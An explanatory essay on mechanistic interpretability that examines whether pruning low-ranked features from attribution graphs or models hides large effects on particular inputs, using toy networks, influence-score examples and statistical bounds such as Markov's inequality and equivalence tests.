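# Whether low-ranked features removed by pruning affect a model's behaviour on specific inputs

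## What is removed when low-ranked features are pruned?

Pruning a neural network means ranking its parts by some score of importance and removing the lowest-ranked ones. Mozer and Smolensky published a method for finding and pruning irrelevant units in 1988, and LeCun and colleagues did something similar with individual weights a year later, according to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Some researchers now prune to get a description of a network that is short enough for a person to read, and others to get a smaller network that takes less compute to run. In both cases, the usual evidence that the removed parts did not matter is a small change in an average over many inputs. This does not show whether those parts affect the output on any particular input.

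### From text to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It first turns each input token into a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position. The attention heads and the MLP both add their results to a running total at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then rescales the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

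In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model that assigns a 65% probability to "basketball" after the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". This prompt will serve as an example throughout.

To evaluate a model, researchers take real text and look at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. If the next token is "basketball", a probability of 65% gives a loss of 0.43, while 5% gives a loss of 3.0. Papers usually report the mean loss over a very large number of tokens.

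Loss depends only on the probability of the right token. KL divergence compares two whole distributions, for instance the full model's output $P$ and the pruned model's output $Q$ on the same prompt:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is a sum over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose pruning leaves "basketball" at 65% but moves most of the remaining probability from "football" to "golf". The loss on "basketball" stays at 0.43, but the KL divergence is well above zero.

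Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model's computation can reconstruct the head of its output distribution, meaning the most likely tokens. A pruned model could therefore match the original on these tokens and still give less likely tokens the wrong probabilities.

### Features, circuits and ablation

The obvious parts to rank would be the neurons, but a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions or learned units inside the network that respond to some property of the input. One way to find them is to train a transcoder, a second network that reads what goes into an MLP and tries to reproduce what comes out. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write it in two lines:

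$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the input to the MLP, $\tilde{h}'$ is the transcoder's copy of the MLP's output, and each entry of $z$ is one feature. The list $z$ is often 32 or more times as long as $h$, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero on any given input. The hope is that each of the few active entries then stands for one recognisable thing. The copy is never perfect, and the part of the output it misses remains as an unexplained error.

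A component is anything a researcher can remove separately, such as a feature, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a single weight or a piece of a weight matrix. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with a neutral or unrelated value, often zero, and running the model again to see what changes. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task.

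On the Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found two main routes to the answer. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general. The other starts from the name and raises "basketball" while lowering "football". When they ablated the features in either route, the logit of "basketball" changed a lot and the features in the other route changed comparatively little, as expected if the two routes are parallel.

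They find these routes in an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Pruning an explanation and pruning a model

Before pruning, attribution graphs are too big to read. Ameisen and colleagues find about a hundred active features at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Hanna and colleagues note that not every active feature affects the output. The software therefore scores each node by its estimated influence on the output and removes those with low scores. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth, but the smaller graph explains 20% less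 of the behaviour.

Pruning removes low-ranked features from an explanation of the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. On the next run, the activity those features described still occurs and has the same effect. The shorter explanation can therefore omit a cause of the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues mention that their simplified diagrams often leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. A feature's absence from a diagram is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't need it.

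Pruning a model, by contrast, means deleting weights, heads or whole layers and then using the network that remains. Companies are interested because fewer weights can mean less memory and less arithmetic per token. The deleted parts no longer contribute to any output, including the model's answer to the Jordan prompt, so the question is whether the outputs change and on which inputs.

To check a circuit, researchers commonly ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the full model's output, so during the test they have pruned the model too. If the outputs match, the circuit can produce the answer by itself, but the full model may produce it in a different way. Cancelling components, discussed below, are one reason this can happen.

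### Three meanings of "does not matter"

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that finds smaller circuits than earlier methods while maintaining task performance. It concludes that many neurons inside supposedly important components are "in fact irrelevant". Conclusions like this are common and can mean at least three things.

The weakest form of irrelevance is average irrelevance, which means that removing the components barely changes a mean score over a dataset, such as loss, accuracy or KL divergence from the full model.

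A stronger claim, per-input irrelevance, is that $D(f(x)\,\|\,f_{-R}(x))$ stays below some small tolerance for every input $x$ in a set that the claim must specify. Here $f(x)$ is the full model's output on $x$, and $f_{-R}(x)$ is its output without the set of components $R$. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a version for image models in which the circuit must agree with the model, up to a tolerance, on a continuous region around each sample image. They use verification software to prove that it does. Circuits that other methods had found by checking samples failed this test, and in the paper's experiments minute changes to the image were enough to break the agreement.

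The strongest claim is irrelevance in any combination, which comes from work that splits a network's weights into many components and identifies which ones a given input needs. Under the definition in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), if a set $R$ of components is fully unimportant on an input, the output stays the same when each component in $R$ is multiplied by any number between 0 and 1, chosen separately for each component. This covers removing all of the components, only some of them, or a fraction of each.

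If the measure and the inputs stay the same, a feature that is irrelevant in any combination is also irrelevant on each input, and a feature that is irrelevant on each input is also irrelevant on average. Neither implication holds in reverse, and a very small network is enough to show why.

### A toy network

A hypothetical network completes sentences about famous basketball players and can output only two tokens, "basketball" and "baseball". It computes one number $y$, and the probability of "basketball" is $1/(1+e^{-y})$. The number $y$ starts at 3 on every prompt. Component A subtracts 6 if the prompt is about Michael Jordan in 1994, when he was playing minor-league baseball, and otherwise does nothing. On every prompt, component B adds 6 and component C subtracts 6. The test set has 1,000 prompts, only one of which is about Jordan in 1994.

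| Removed | P("basketball"), ordinary prompt | P("basketball"), 1994 prompt | Mean KL divergence from full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| A | 95% | 95% | 0.003 |
| B and C | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| B only | 5% | under 0.1% | 2.7 |
| C only | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.24 |
| Half of B | 50% | 0.2% | 0.50 |

Component A is irrelevant on average but not on every input. Removing it gives a mean KL divergence of 0.003 and lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.9%, which most people would accept. But on the 1994 prompt, the KL divergence is 2.7 and the network confidently gives the wrong sport.

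B and C cancel exactly, so together they have per-input irrelevance on all 1,000 prompts. They do not have "irrelevance in any combination", because removing B alone flips the ordinary answers, and removing half of B makes either answer equally likely.

Ranking the components by the mean effect of removing each one alone makes this worse. A comes last by a wide margin, behind C and then B, even though A is the only one of the three that an engineer needs to keep.

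The right standard depends on what one is pruning. The engineer can delete B and C together without changing the output, since the compressed network will never run with only one of them. Per-input irrelevance is enough for that purpose, and irrelevance in any combination is stricter than necessary. If a researcher leaves B and C out of an explanation of the original network, the explanation still gives the right output on every prompt, but it omits two large effects that are present on every run. Anyone who relied on it while editing the network could weaken B and not understand why the output changed.

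Hadad and colleagues give a similar example in Boolean logic. Their circuit has one part that carries the input $x_2$ and two that each carry the input $x_1$, and it combines all three with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the circuit returns $x_2$. Removing any single part makes the output wrong for some input, so testing parts one at a time would suggest that all three are necessary. But removing both copies of $x_1$ together never changes the output.

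### How strict should the test be?

There is a good argument for requiring that the removed pieces be irrelevant in any combination. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes how a misleading decomposition could pass without this requirement. It could consist of specialist networks, each able to do one of the target network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it, plus one last piece equal to the target's weights minus the sum of all the specialists. These pieces add up to the correct weights, and on each task a single piece reproduces the target's performance, but none of them need have anything to do with how the target works. Partial removals reveal the problem because the leftover piece and the unused specialists cancel only when all of them are present in full.

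*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) adds a practical reason to require that the pieces a prompt does not need stay harmless when some of them are restored. Researchers want to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model. If two prompts need different sets of pieces, a network containing both sets should still handle both prompts, even though it includes pieces that each prompt does not need.

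They tried to meet the strict standard on a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use, and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter at each token. It predicted an average of 205 per token. Keeping only the pieces with a predicted importance above zero raised the mean loss from 2.71 to 2.94. This increase is larger than it sounds, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

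The next test was a search for the most damaging combination of full and partial ablations, in which only pieces with a predicted importance of zero could be fully ablated. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, cutting an answer's probability from 95% to 5% in the toy network gives a divergence of 2.7. So even a decomposition trained specifically to pass this test fails it badly when the search runs long enough.

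It is less clear that every such failure should count. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit random interference in otherwise idle circuitry, and that requiring descriptions to withstand this would rule out short ones that most researchers would accept. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. They also concede that the "inactive" circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output, although this shows up only for very particular ablations on very particular inputs.

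## How does an attribution graph decide which features to drop?

Ameisen and colleagues prune the attribution graph using influence scores that they calculate from the graph alone, without removing anything from the model. How much a low rank means therefore depends on how they build the graph and what the calculation leaves out.

### Building the graph

A standard transcoder approximates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with this transcoder produces a replacement model. Their largest replacement model for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded easy prompts.

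They therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's errors at every token and layer, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze that run's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the factors that rescale the running totals between layers. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may use different mechanisms to produce it.

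With those parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Hanna and colleagues' software traces the ten most likely outputs, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.

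### Scoring the nodes

A made-up graph for the Jordan prompt has five nodes: the token "Jordan", a "Michael Jordan" feature, a "baseball" feature, an error node and the logit of "basketball".

| Target | Inputs | Inputs after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" feature | token +4.0, error +1.0 | token 0.8, error 0.2 |
| "baseball" feature | token +2.0, "Michael Jordan" +2.0 | token 0.5, "Michael Jordan" 0.5 |
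| "basketball" logit | "Michael Jordan" +3.5, "baseball" −1.0, error +0.5 | "Michael Jordan" 0.7, "baseball" 0.2, error 0.1 |

The third column is the result of taking the absolute value of every edge in the second column and dividing each node's inputs by their total, so that they sum to 1. The "baseball" feature now has a weight of 0.2, which no longer shows that it lowers the logit. Ameisen and colleagues mention that one could set negative edges to zero instead, but then this feature would have no influence.

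Let $A$ be the matrix of normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. It contains the effects that take one step. $A^2$ contains the effects that take two steps, found by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The row of $B$ for the "basketball" logit gives the influence of every other node on it:

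| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" feature | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 40% | 40% |
| Token "Jordan" | 0 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 37% | 77% |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 13% | 90% |
| "baseball" feature | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 10% | 100% |

The token ranks second even though it has no direct edge to the logit. The "baseball" feature has twice the direct effect of the error node but ranks below it, because the error node also feeds the "Michael Jordan" feature.

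A node's influence can also be understood as the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit passes through it. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, with probability equal to that input's normalised weight. If the graph traces several output tokens, influence is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

In the last step, the software sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top as long as the running total stays within a threshold, 80% by default. In the example, this leaves the token, the "Michael Jordan" feature and the logit. The software then scores each remaining edge by its weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary". They set them by hand to keep the important paths while keeping the graph readable.

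### How much of the computation is left?

The replacement score is one of two scores that describe how much of the computation a graph captures. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of paths from the input tokens to the output that run entirely through features, with stronger paths counting for more. In the random walk, it is the chance of ending at a token rather than an error node, which is 0.74 in the example.

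The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the example, the shares are 0.9 for the logit (weight 1), 0.8 for the "Michael Jordan" feature (weight 0.8) and 1.0 for the "baseball" feature (weight 0.2), so the completeness score is 0.87.

An error node lowers the completeness score less than the replacement score, because it counts against only one node's inputs rather than a whole path. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues got completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, respectively.

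After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors. In the five-node example, the replacement score falls from 0.74 to 0.56 and the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.74. Ameisen and colleagues report what happens to a real graph, for a prompt in which the model has to complete an acronym:

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
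| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces the completeness score by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and reduces the score by 0.12. On average, removing a node in the second batch reduces the score about ten times as much as removing one in the first. A good ranking should produce this pattern, but it is weak evidence that the dropped nodes don't matter, because the completeness score uses the same edge weights as the ranking. If the weights underestimate a feature's influence, the score will also underestimate the effect of dropping it.

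At the default threshold, the graph leaves 30% of the weighted inputs unexplained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a higher threshold of 0.95, which keeps four times as many nodes on the acronym prompt.

The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues display are even smaller than the pruned graphs, since they show only the parts the researchers found most interesting. The researchers deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams suffice to explain the output, because the diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary parts. They leave the question of how much information is lost to future work.

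### A small share can decide the answer

Influence measures a feature's share of all contributions to the output, not whether the feature decides the answer. The software of Hanna and colleagues can build a graph that traces the difference between two logits, such as "basketball" minus "baseball". Suppose, for simplicity, that all the features act on the output directly. If those in favour of "basketball" contribute +6.0 in total and those against it contribute −5.7, "basketball" leads by 0.3.

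One of these features contributes +0.4. The sizes of all the contributions add up to 11.7, so its share is about 3%. If every other contribution is larger, it ranks last, and any threshold below 100% drops it. But without this feature "basketball" would trail by 0.1, and the model would answer "baseball".

Removing any other feature that adds more than 0.3 in favour of "basketball" would also flip the answer, so the features at the top of the list may well belong there. But the ranking divides each feature's contribution by 11.7, while the answer depends on the margin of 0.3. If the totals were +6.0 and −1.0, the same feature would have a larger share, about 6%, and could rank higher, even though it would matter less to the answer because removing it would still leave "basketball" ahead by 4.6.

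A transcoder feature in the middle of the graph is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold, so a small input can determine whether the feature is active. That input's attribution still reflects only its small share of the total.

None of this shows how often real answers depend on low-ranked features. To find out, a researcher should look at the margin between the top answers as well as the influence scores, because a small contribution is most likely to matter when the margin is narrow.

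### Does influence predict what ablation does?

Ameisen and colleagues checked their scores against the real model by ablating every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the KL divergence from the model's normal output. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output, and then its activity.

They also compared one feature's influence on another with how much ablating the first changed the second's activity. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, relatively few pairs had a low influence but a large effect. Those are the pairs to worry about when pruning, so this is decent evidence that a low score usually means a small effect.

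The researchers kept attention patterns frozen during these tests, which made the direct effects in the graph almost certain to appear, so the tests mainly checked the indirect effects. They also ablated features one at a time, which would miss weak features that matter only together. And 0.72 is an average over 20 prompts, so some features on some prompts could be badly misranked.

The graph also becomes less reliable across more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the effects were less accurate than their directions. An early feature can affect the output through many layers, so its score is probably less reliable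 than that of a feature near the end.

Features can also be ranked by ablating each one, but *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that this works poorly with cross-layer transcoders because most single features had no measurable effect. On average, only about 185 features per circuit had one in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 255 in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, so the method had to order the rest at random. Rankings based on gradients did better. They differed from one another when the researchers kept few features and converged once they kept 400 or more, so the choice of ranking matters most for small circuits, which are the ones people can read.

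### What never gets a rank

Error nodes receive an influence score, as in the five-node example, but whatever the transcoder failed to capture inside them gets no score of its own. Ameisen and colleagues could usually find interesting mechanisms anyway. One exception was a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. If important features were at work there, pruning could not have kept them.

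The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognises a name. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off and what turned them off. The graph for that prompt contains only active features, so the "can't answer" features are absent before the ranking starts. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", focusing on features that were active in at least one of the two.

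The graph also takes attention patterns as given. It shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model correctly answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that computation determines where the model attends. They say their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

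An attribution graph does not measure how nodes shape attention patterns, and this affects the ranking of nodes that do appear. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has minimal influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly contributes by shaping the attention patterns. If so, a node can rank near the bottom because the graph leaves out its main contribution.

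### Different thresholds, different graphs

The edges that remain in an attribution graph depend on the pruning threshold. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs at many settings, using short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In an analysis with three settings, 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any of the graphs appeared in all three, and 73% appeared in just one. The 2.5% mostly reflects how much smaller the strictest graph was, since the other two contained all of it.

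A more informative comparison used nine pruning settings, some of which removed many nodes but few edges, while others did the reverse. On average, two graphs of the same prompt shared about a third of the edges that appeared in either one. But the edges kept under all nine settings carried 81% of the total direct effect in Gemma and 89% in Llama, so the graphs differed mostly in their weak edges.

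Nodes that survive pruning at some thresholds but not others still affect the output. Parekh copied the activity of certain nodes from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. Copying only the nodes that survived every setting moved the output 57% as far as copying all the nodes that survived any setting. Much of the effect therefore depended on nodes that at least one reasonable threshold would have dropped.

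Changing the threshold can greatly change a circuit's size with little effect on its average performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of this on a different kind of circuit, found by an automated search that ablates connections. Varying the threshold changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three. The researchers also measured each circuit's accuracy on other kinds of input as a percentage of its accuracy on the kind it was found on. This percentage changed by at most 5.5 points.

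The same threshold can also remove very different amounts from different models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced features in an image generator and used the same thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues, 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, except that they kept all the error nodes. Less than half of the nodes remained in their graphs after pruning, whereas Ameisen and colleagues typically kept a tenth.

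### Different transcoders, different graphs

The choice of transcoder determines which features there are to rank. It also affects the scores, sometimes unexpectedly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. The design that copied the MLPs least accurately had the second-highest replacement score because it allowed 452 active features per token, while the best design allowed 360. With more features active, more of the influence could pass through features rather than errors.

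A graph can get a perfect replacement score without a transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that graphs made from the model's own neurons score 1.0 when all the neurons are included. With only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons and another did not. A high score therefore shows that little is missing from the graph, but not that its nodes are easy to understand.

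A more serious problem is that a transcoder can skip a step that the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a two-layer network that computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a neuron in the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly using only first-layer features, which wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, ablating the second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

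This seems to happen because training penalises active features but adds little or no penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. Using early features in place of later ones therefore reduces the total penalty. Ameisen and colleagues saw this as partly an advantage, because it merges long chains of near-identical features. But they noticed that on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other across several layers in a graph made with per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction.

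Some evidence suggests that the shift towards early layers is common in Gemma-2-2B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly over the model. This does not prove that the cross-layer graphs are wrong, because nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma, and per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. But if a cross-layer transcoder skips a step, that step has no node in the graph, so changing the pruning threshold will not add it.

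## How can a small average change in loss conceal failures on particular inputs?

Suppose pruning raises a model's mean loss over 1,000 prompts by 0.005 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Very different changes could lie behind this number:

| Effect of pruning on the loss | Mean change | Largest increase | Prompts that change by 1 nat or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.005 on every prompt | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
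| Rises by 5 on one prompt | 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| Rises by 1 on 100 prompts and falls by 1 on 95 | 0.005 | 1 | 195 |

A small rise in loss spread equally across all prompts can lower the probability of a right answer from 95% to 94.5%, which nobody would notice. A rise of 5 nats on one prompt lowers that probability from 95% to 0.6%.

### Dilution and cancellation

A large change in loss on a few inputs barely affects the mean because it is divided by the total number of inputs, as with the single failure in the table. With a million prompts instead of 1,000, the same failure would raise the mean by only 0.000005.

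Averaging can also give a low rank to a feature that has a large effect on only a few inputs, which is why component A came last in the toy network. If features are ranked by their mean effect on loss, one that lowers loss by 5 nats on only one prompt in 1,000 gets the same score as one that lowers it by 0.005 nats on every prompt.

Changes can cancel in the average when a model gets worse on some inputs and better on others. If the loss fell by 1 nat on 100 prompts instead of 95, the mean would not move, even though a fifth of the prompts had changed. B and C in the toy network cancel inside the network on each prompt instead. Changes can cancel in accuracy too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports 145 cases among 1,707 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions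 right. These compressed models store their weights at lower precision instead of having fewer weights, but changes cancel in an average the same way for both kinds of compression.

Lower loss on some tokens can offset higher loss on others in the average, but only to a limited extent, because loss can't go below zero. If the original model gives the right token a probability of 95%, its loss is 0.05, so pruning can lower the loss by at most 0.05 but can raise it by any amount. Large improvements are possible only where the original model was unsure or wrong. Ordinary text still allows many of them, since the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed had a mean loss of 2.71.

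KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel across inputs, but it dilutes just as easily as loss.

### The token that carries the answer

Papers usually average the loss over tokens as well as inputs, which dilutes failures further. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 400 tokens and the last token is the answer. Pruning cuts the probability of the right answer from 95% to 5% but doesn't change the loss on the other 399 tokens. The loss on the last token rises by 2.94 nats, but the mean over the whole solution rises by only 0.007. If this happens on one problem in 100, the mean over all the solutions rises by 0.00007.

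Many papers report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the mean loss. A model with a mean loss of 2.71 has a perplexity of 15.03, and to two decimal places it would still be 15.03 after this change, even though the pruned model gets one more problem in 100 wrong.

Averaging loss over all tokens also gives long documents more weight. A 2,000-token article counts 100 times as much as a 20-token question, so if most of the test set is articles, a model can get worse at short questions with little change in its average loss.

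Loss also doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. When loss is measured, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, so a bad prediction at one token doesn't affect the next. In normal use, the model continues from its own output, so a wrong number early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

### What a mean does guarantee

A small mean KL divergence does rule something out. Suppose a share $s$ of inputs have a KL divergence of at least $t$. These inputs alone contribute at least $s \times t$ to the mean, and the rest can't bring it back down because none of them is negative. Therefore

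$$s \le \frac{\text{mean}}{t}$$

By Markov's inequality, if the mean change in loss is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of inputs can have a change above 1 nat, and at most 0.2% can have one above 5 nats. In the toy network, removing A gives a mean change of 0.0027 nats, which allows at most one prompt in 1,000 to reach 2.7 nats, and one in 1,000 does.

The inequality does not identify these inputs. They could be scattered at random or be every prompt about the dose of a particular drug.

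The cap also holds only for the mix of inputs used in the average. If half of all prompts were about Jordan in 1994, removing A would give a mean of about 1.36 instead of 0.0027. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) argues that inputs that almost never occur in training matter partly because they can become much more common later, especially if people look for them, as they do when writing prompts to get around a model's safety training.

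A mean change in loss doesn't limit how many prompts can get worse, because improvements on other prompts can offset the failures. Applying Markov's inequality to the mean of 0.005 in the table's last row would give a bound of at most 0.5% of prompts worsening by 1 nat, but 10% do. Averaging the absolute values of the changes instead gives 0.195, and the inequality then correctly gives a bound of at most 19.5% of prompts changing by 1 nat.

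Markov's inequality also uses the true mean, which researchers can only estimate from a sample. If a failure occurs on one input in 10,000, about 90% of test sets with 1,000 inputs won't contain it, so it won't affect the means measured on those sets.

### What can a clean test rule out?

Suppose a pruned model fails on a share $r$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent test inputs all pass is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. So a researcher who sees no failures in $n$ samples can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 prompts with no failures, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

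*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to tests in which people try to get harmful answers from a model. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%. If none of 2,100 does, it could be as high as 0.14%. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful answers, and reducing that chance below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts.

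The rule also works for subgroups, and people who monitor drug safety apply it to patients of a certain age or sex, for instance, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 20 of the 1,000 test prompts are about baseball, finding no failures is still compatible with a failure rate on baseball prompts of up to about 14% (the rule gives 15%, but it is less accurate for small samples). A reassuring overall result can therefore be very weak evidence about a small group of inputs.

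To use the $3/n$ rule, a researcher has to decide what counts as a failure. A percentile avoids this. The 99th percentile of the KL divergence is the value that 99% of inputs stay below, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, give a way to bound it from a sample. Let $x_p$ be the true percentile, with $p = 0.99$. Sort the $n$ sampled values from smallest to largest, choose a safety margin $\epsilon$, and take the value at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $\hat{x}_p$. The probability that it is at least as large as the true percentile is

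$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\ n,\ p)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the chance of at most $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $p$. Here, a "success" is a sample from the lowest 99% of the distribution. The bound holds as long as there are fewer than $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$ of these, because the chosen value then has to come from the top 1%.

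With a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, this takes 1,049 samples. The chosen value is the 1,044th smallest, or sixth largest. This works because about ten of the samples should come from the top 1%, and the chance of getting fewer than six is just under 5%.

A looser bound requires fewer samples. For the 95th percentile, a margin of 0.04 requires only 59 samples, but the bound is then the largest value in the sample, which may be far above the true percentile. A margin of 0.01 requires 1,282 samples.

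The samples must also be independent. To test circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, which supplied replacement values for the ablated components. This made a million pairs, but they count these as only 1,000 samples for the bound because the pairs reuse the same prompts. A bound on the 99th percentile also does not limit how bad the remaining 1% can be, however large the sample.

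### Failing to find a difference

Suppose the full model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and the pruned model answers 77, having lost nine right answers and gained six. A standard significance test finds no evidence of a difference (p = 0.61). But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5, so the result doesn't show that the models are equally accurate. Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in favour of it. Treating a non-significant result as proof of equivalence also rewards small tests, because a test with fewer questions is less likely to detect a difference.

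An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as some margin $m$, and keeps it until the data show otherwise. The researcher sets $m$ in advance as the largest difference they would consider unimportant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure for psychologists, which consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out a drop of $m$ or more, and the other a rise of $m$ or more.

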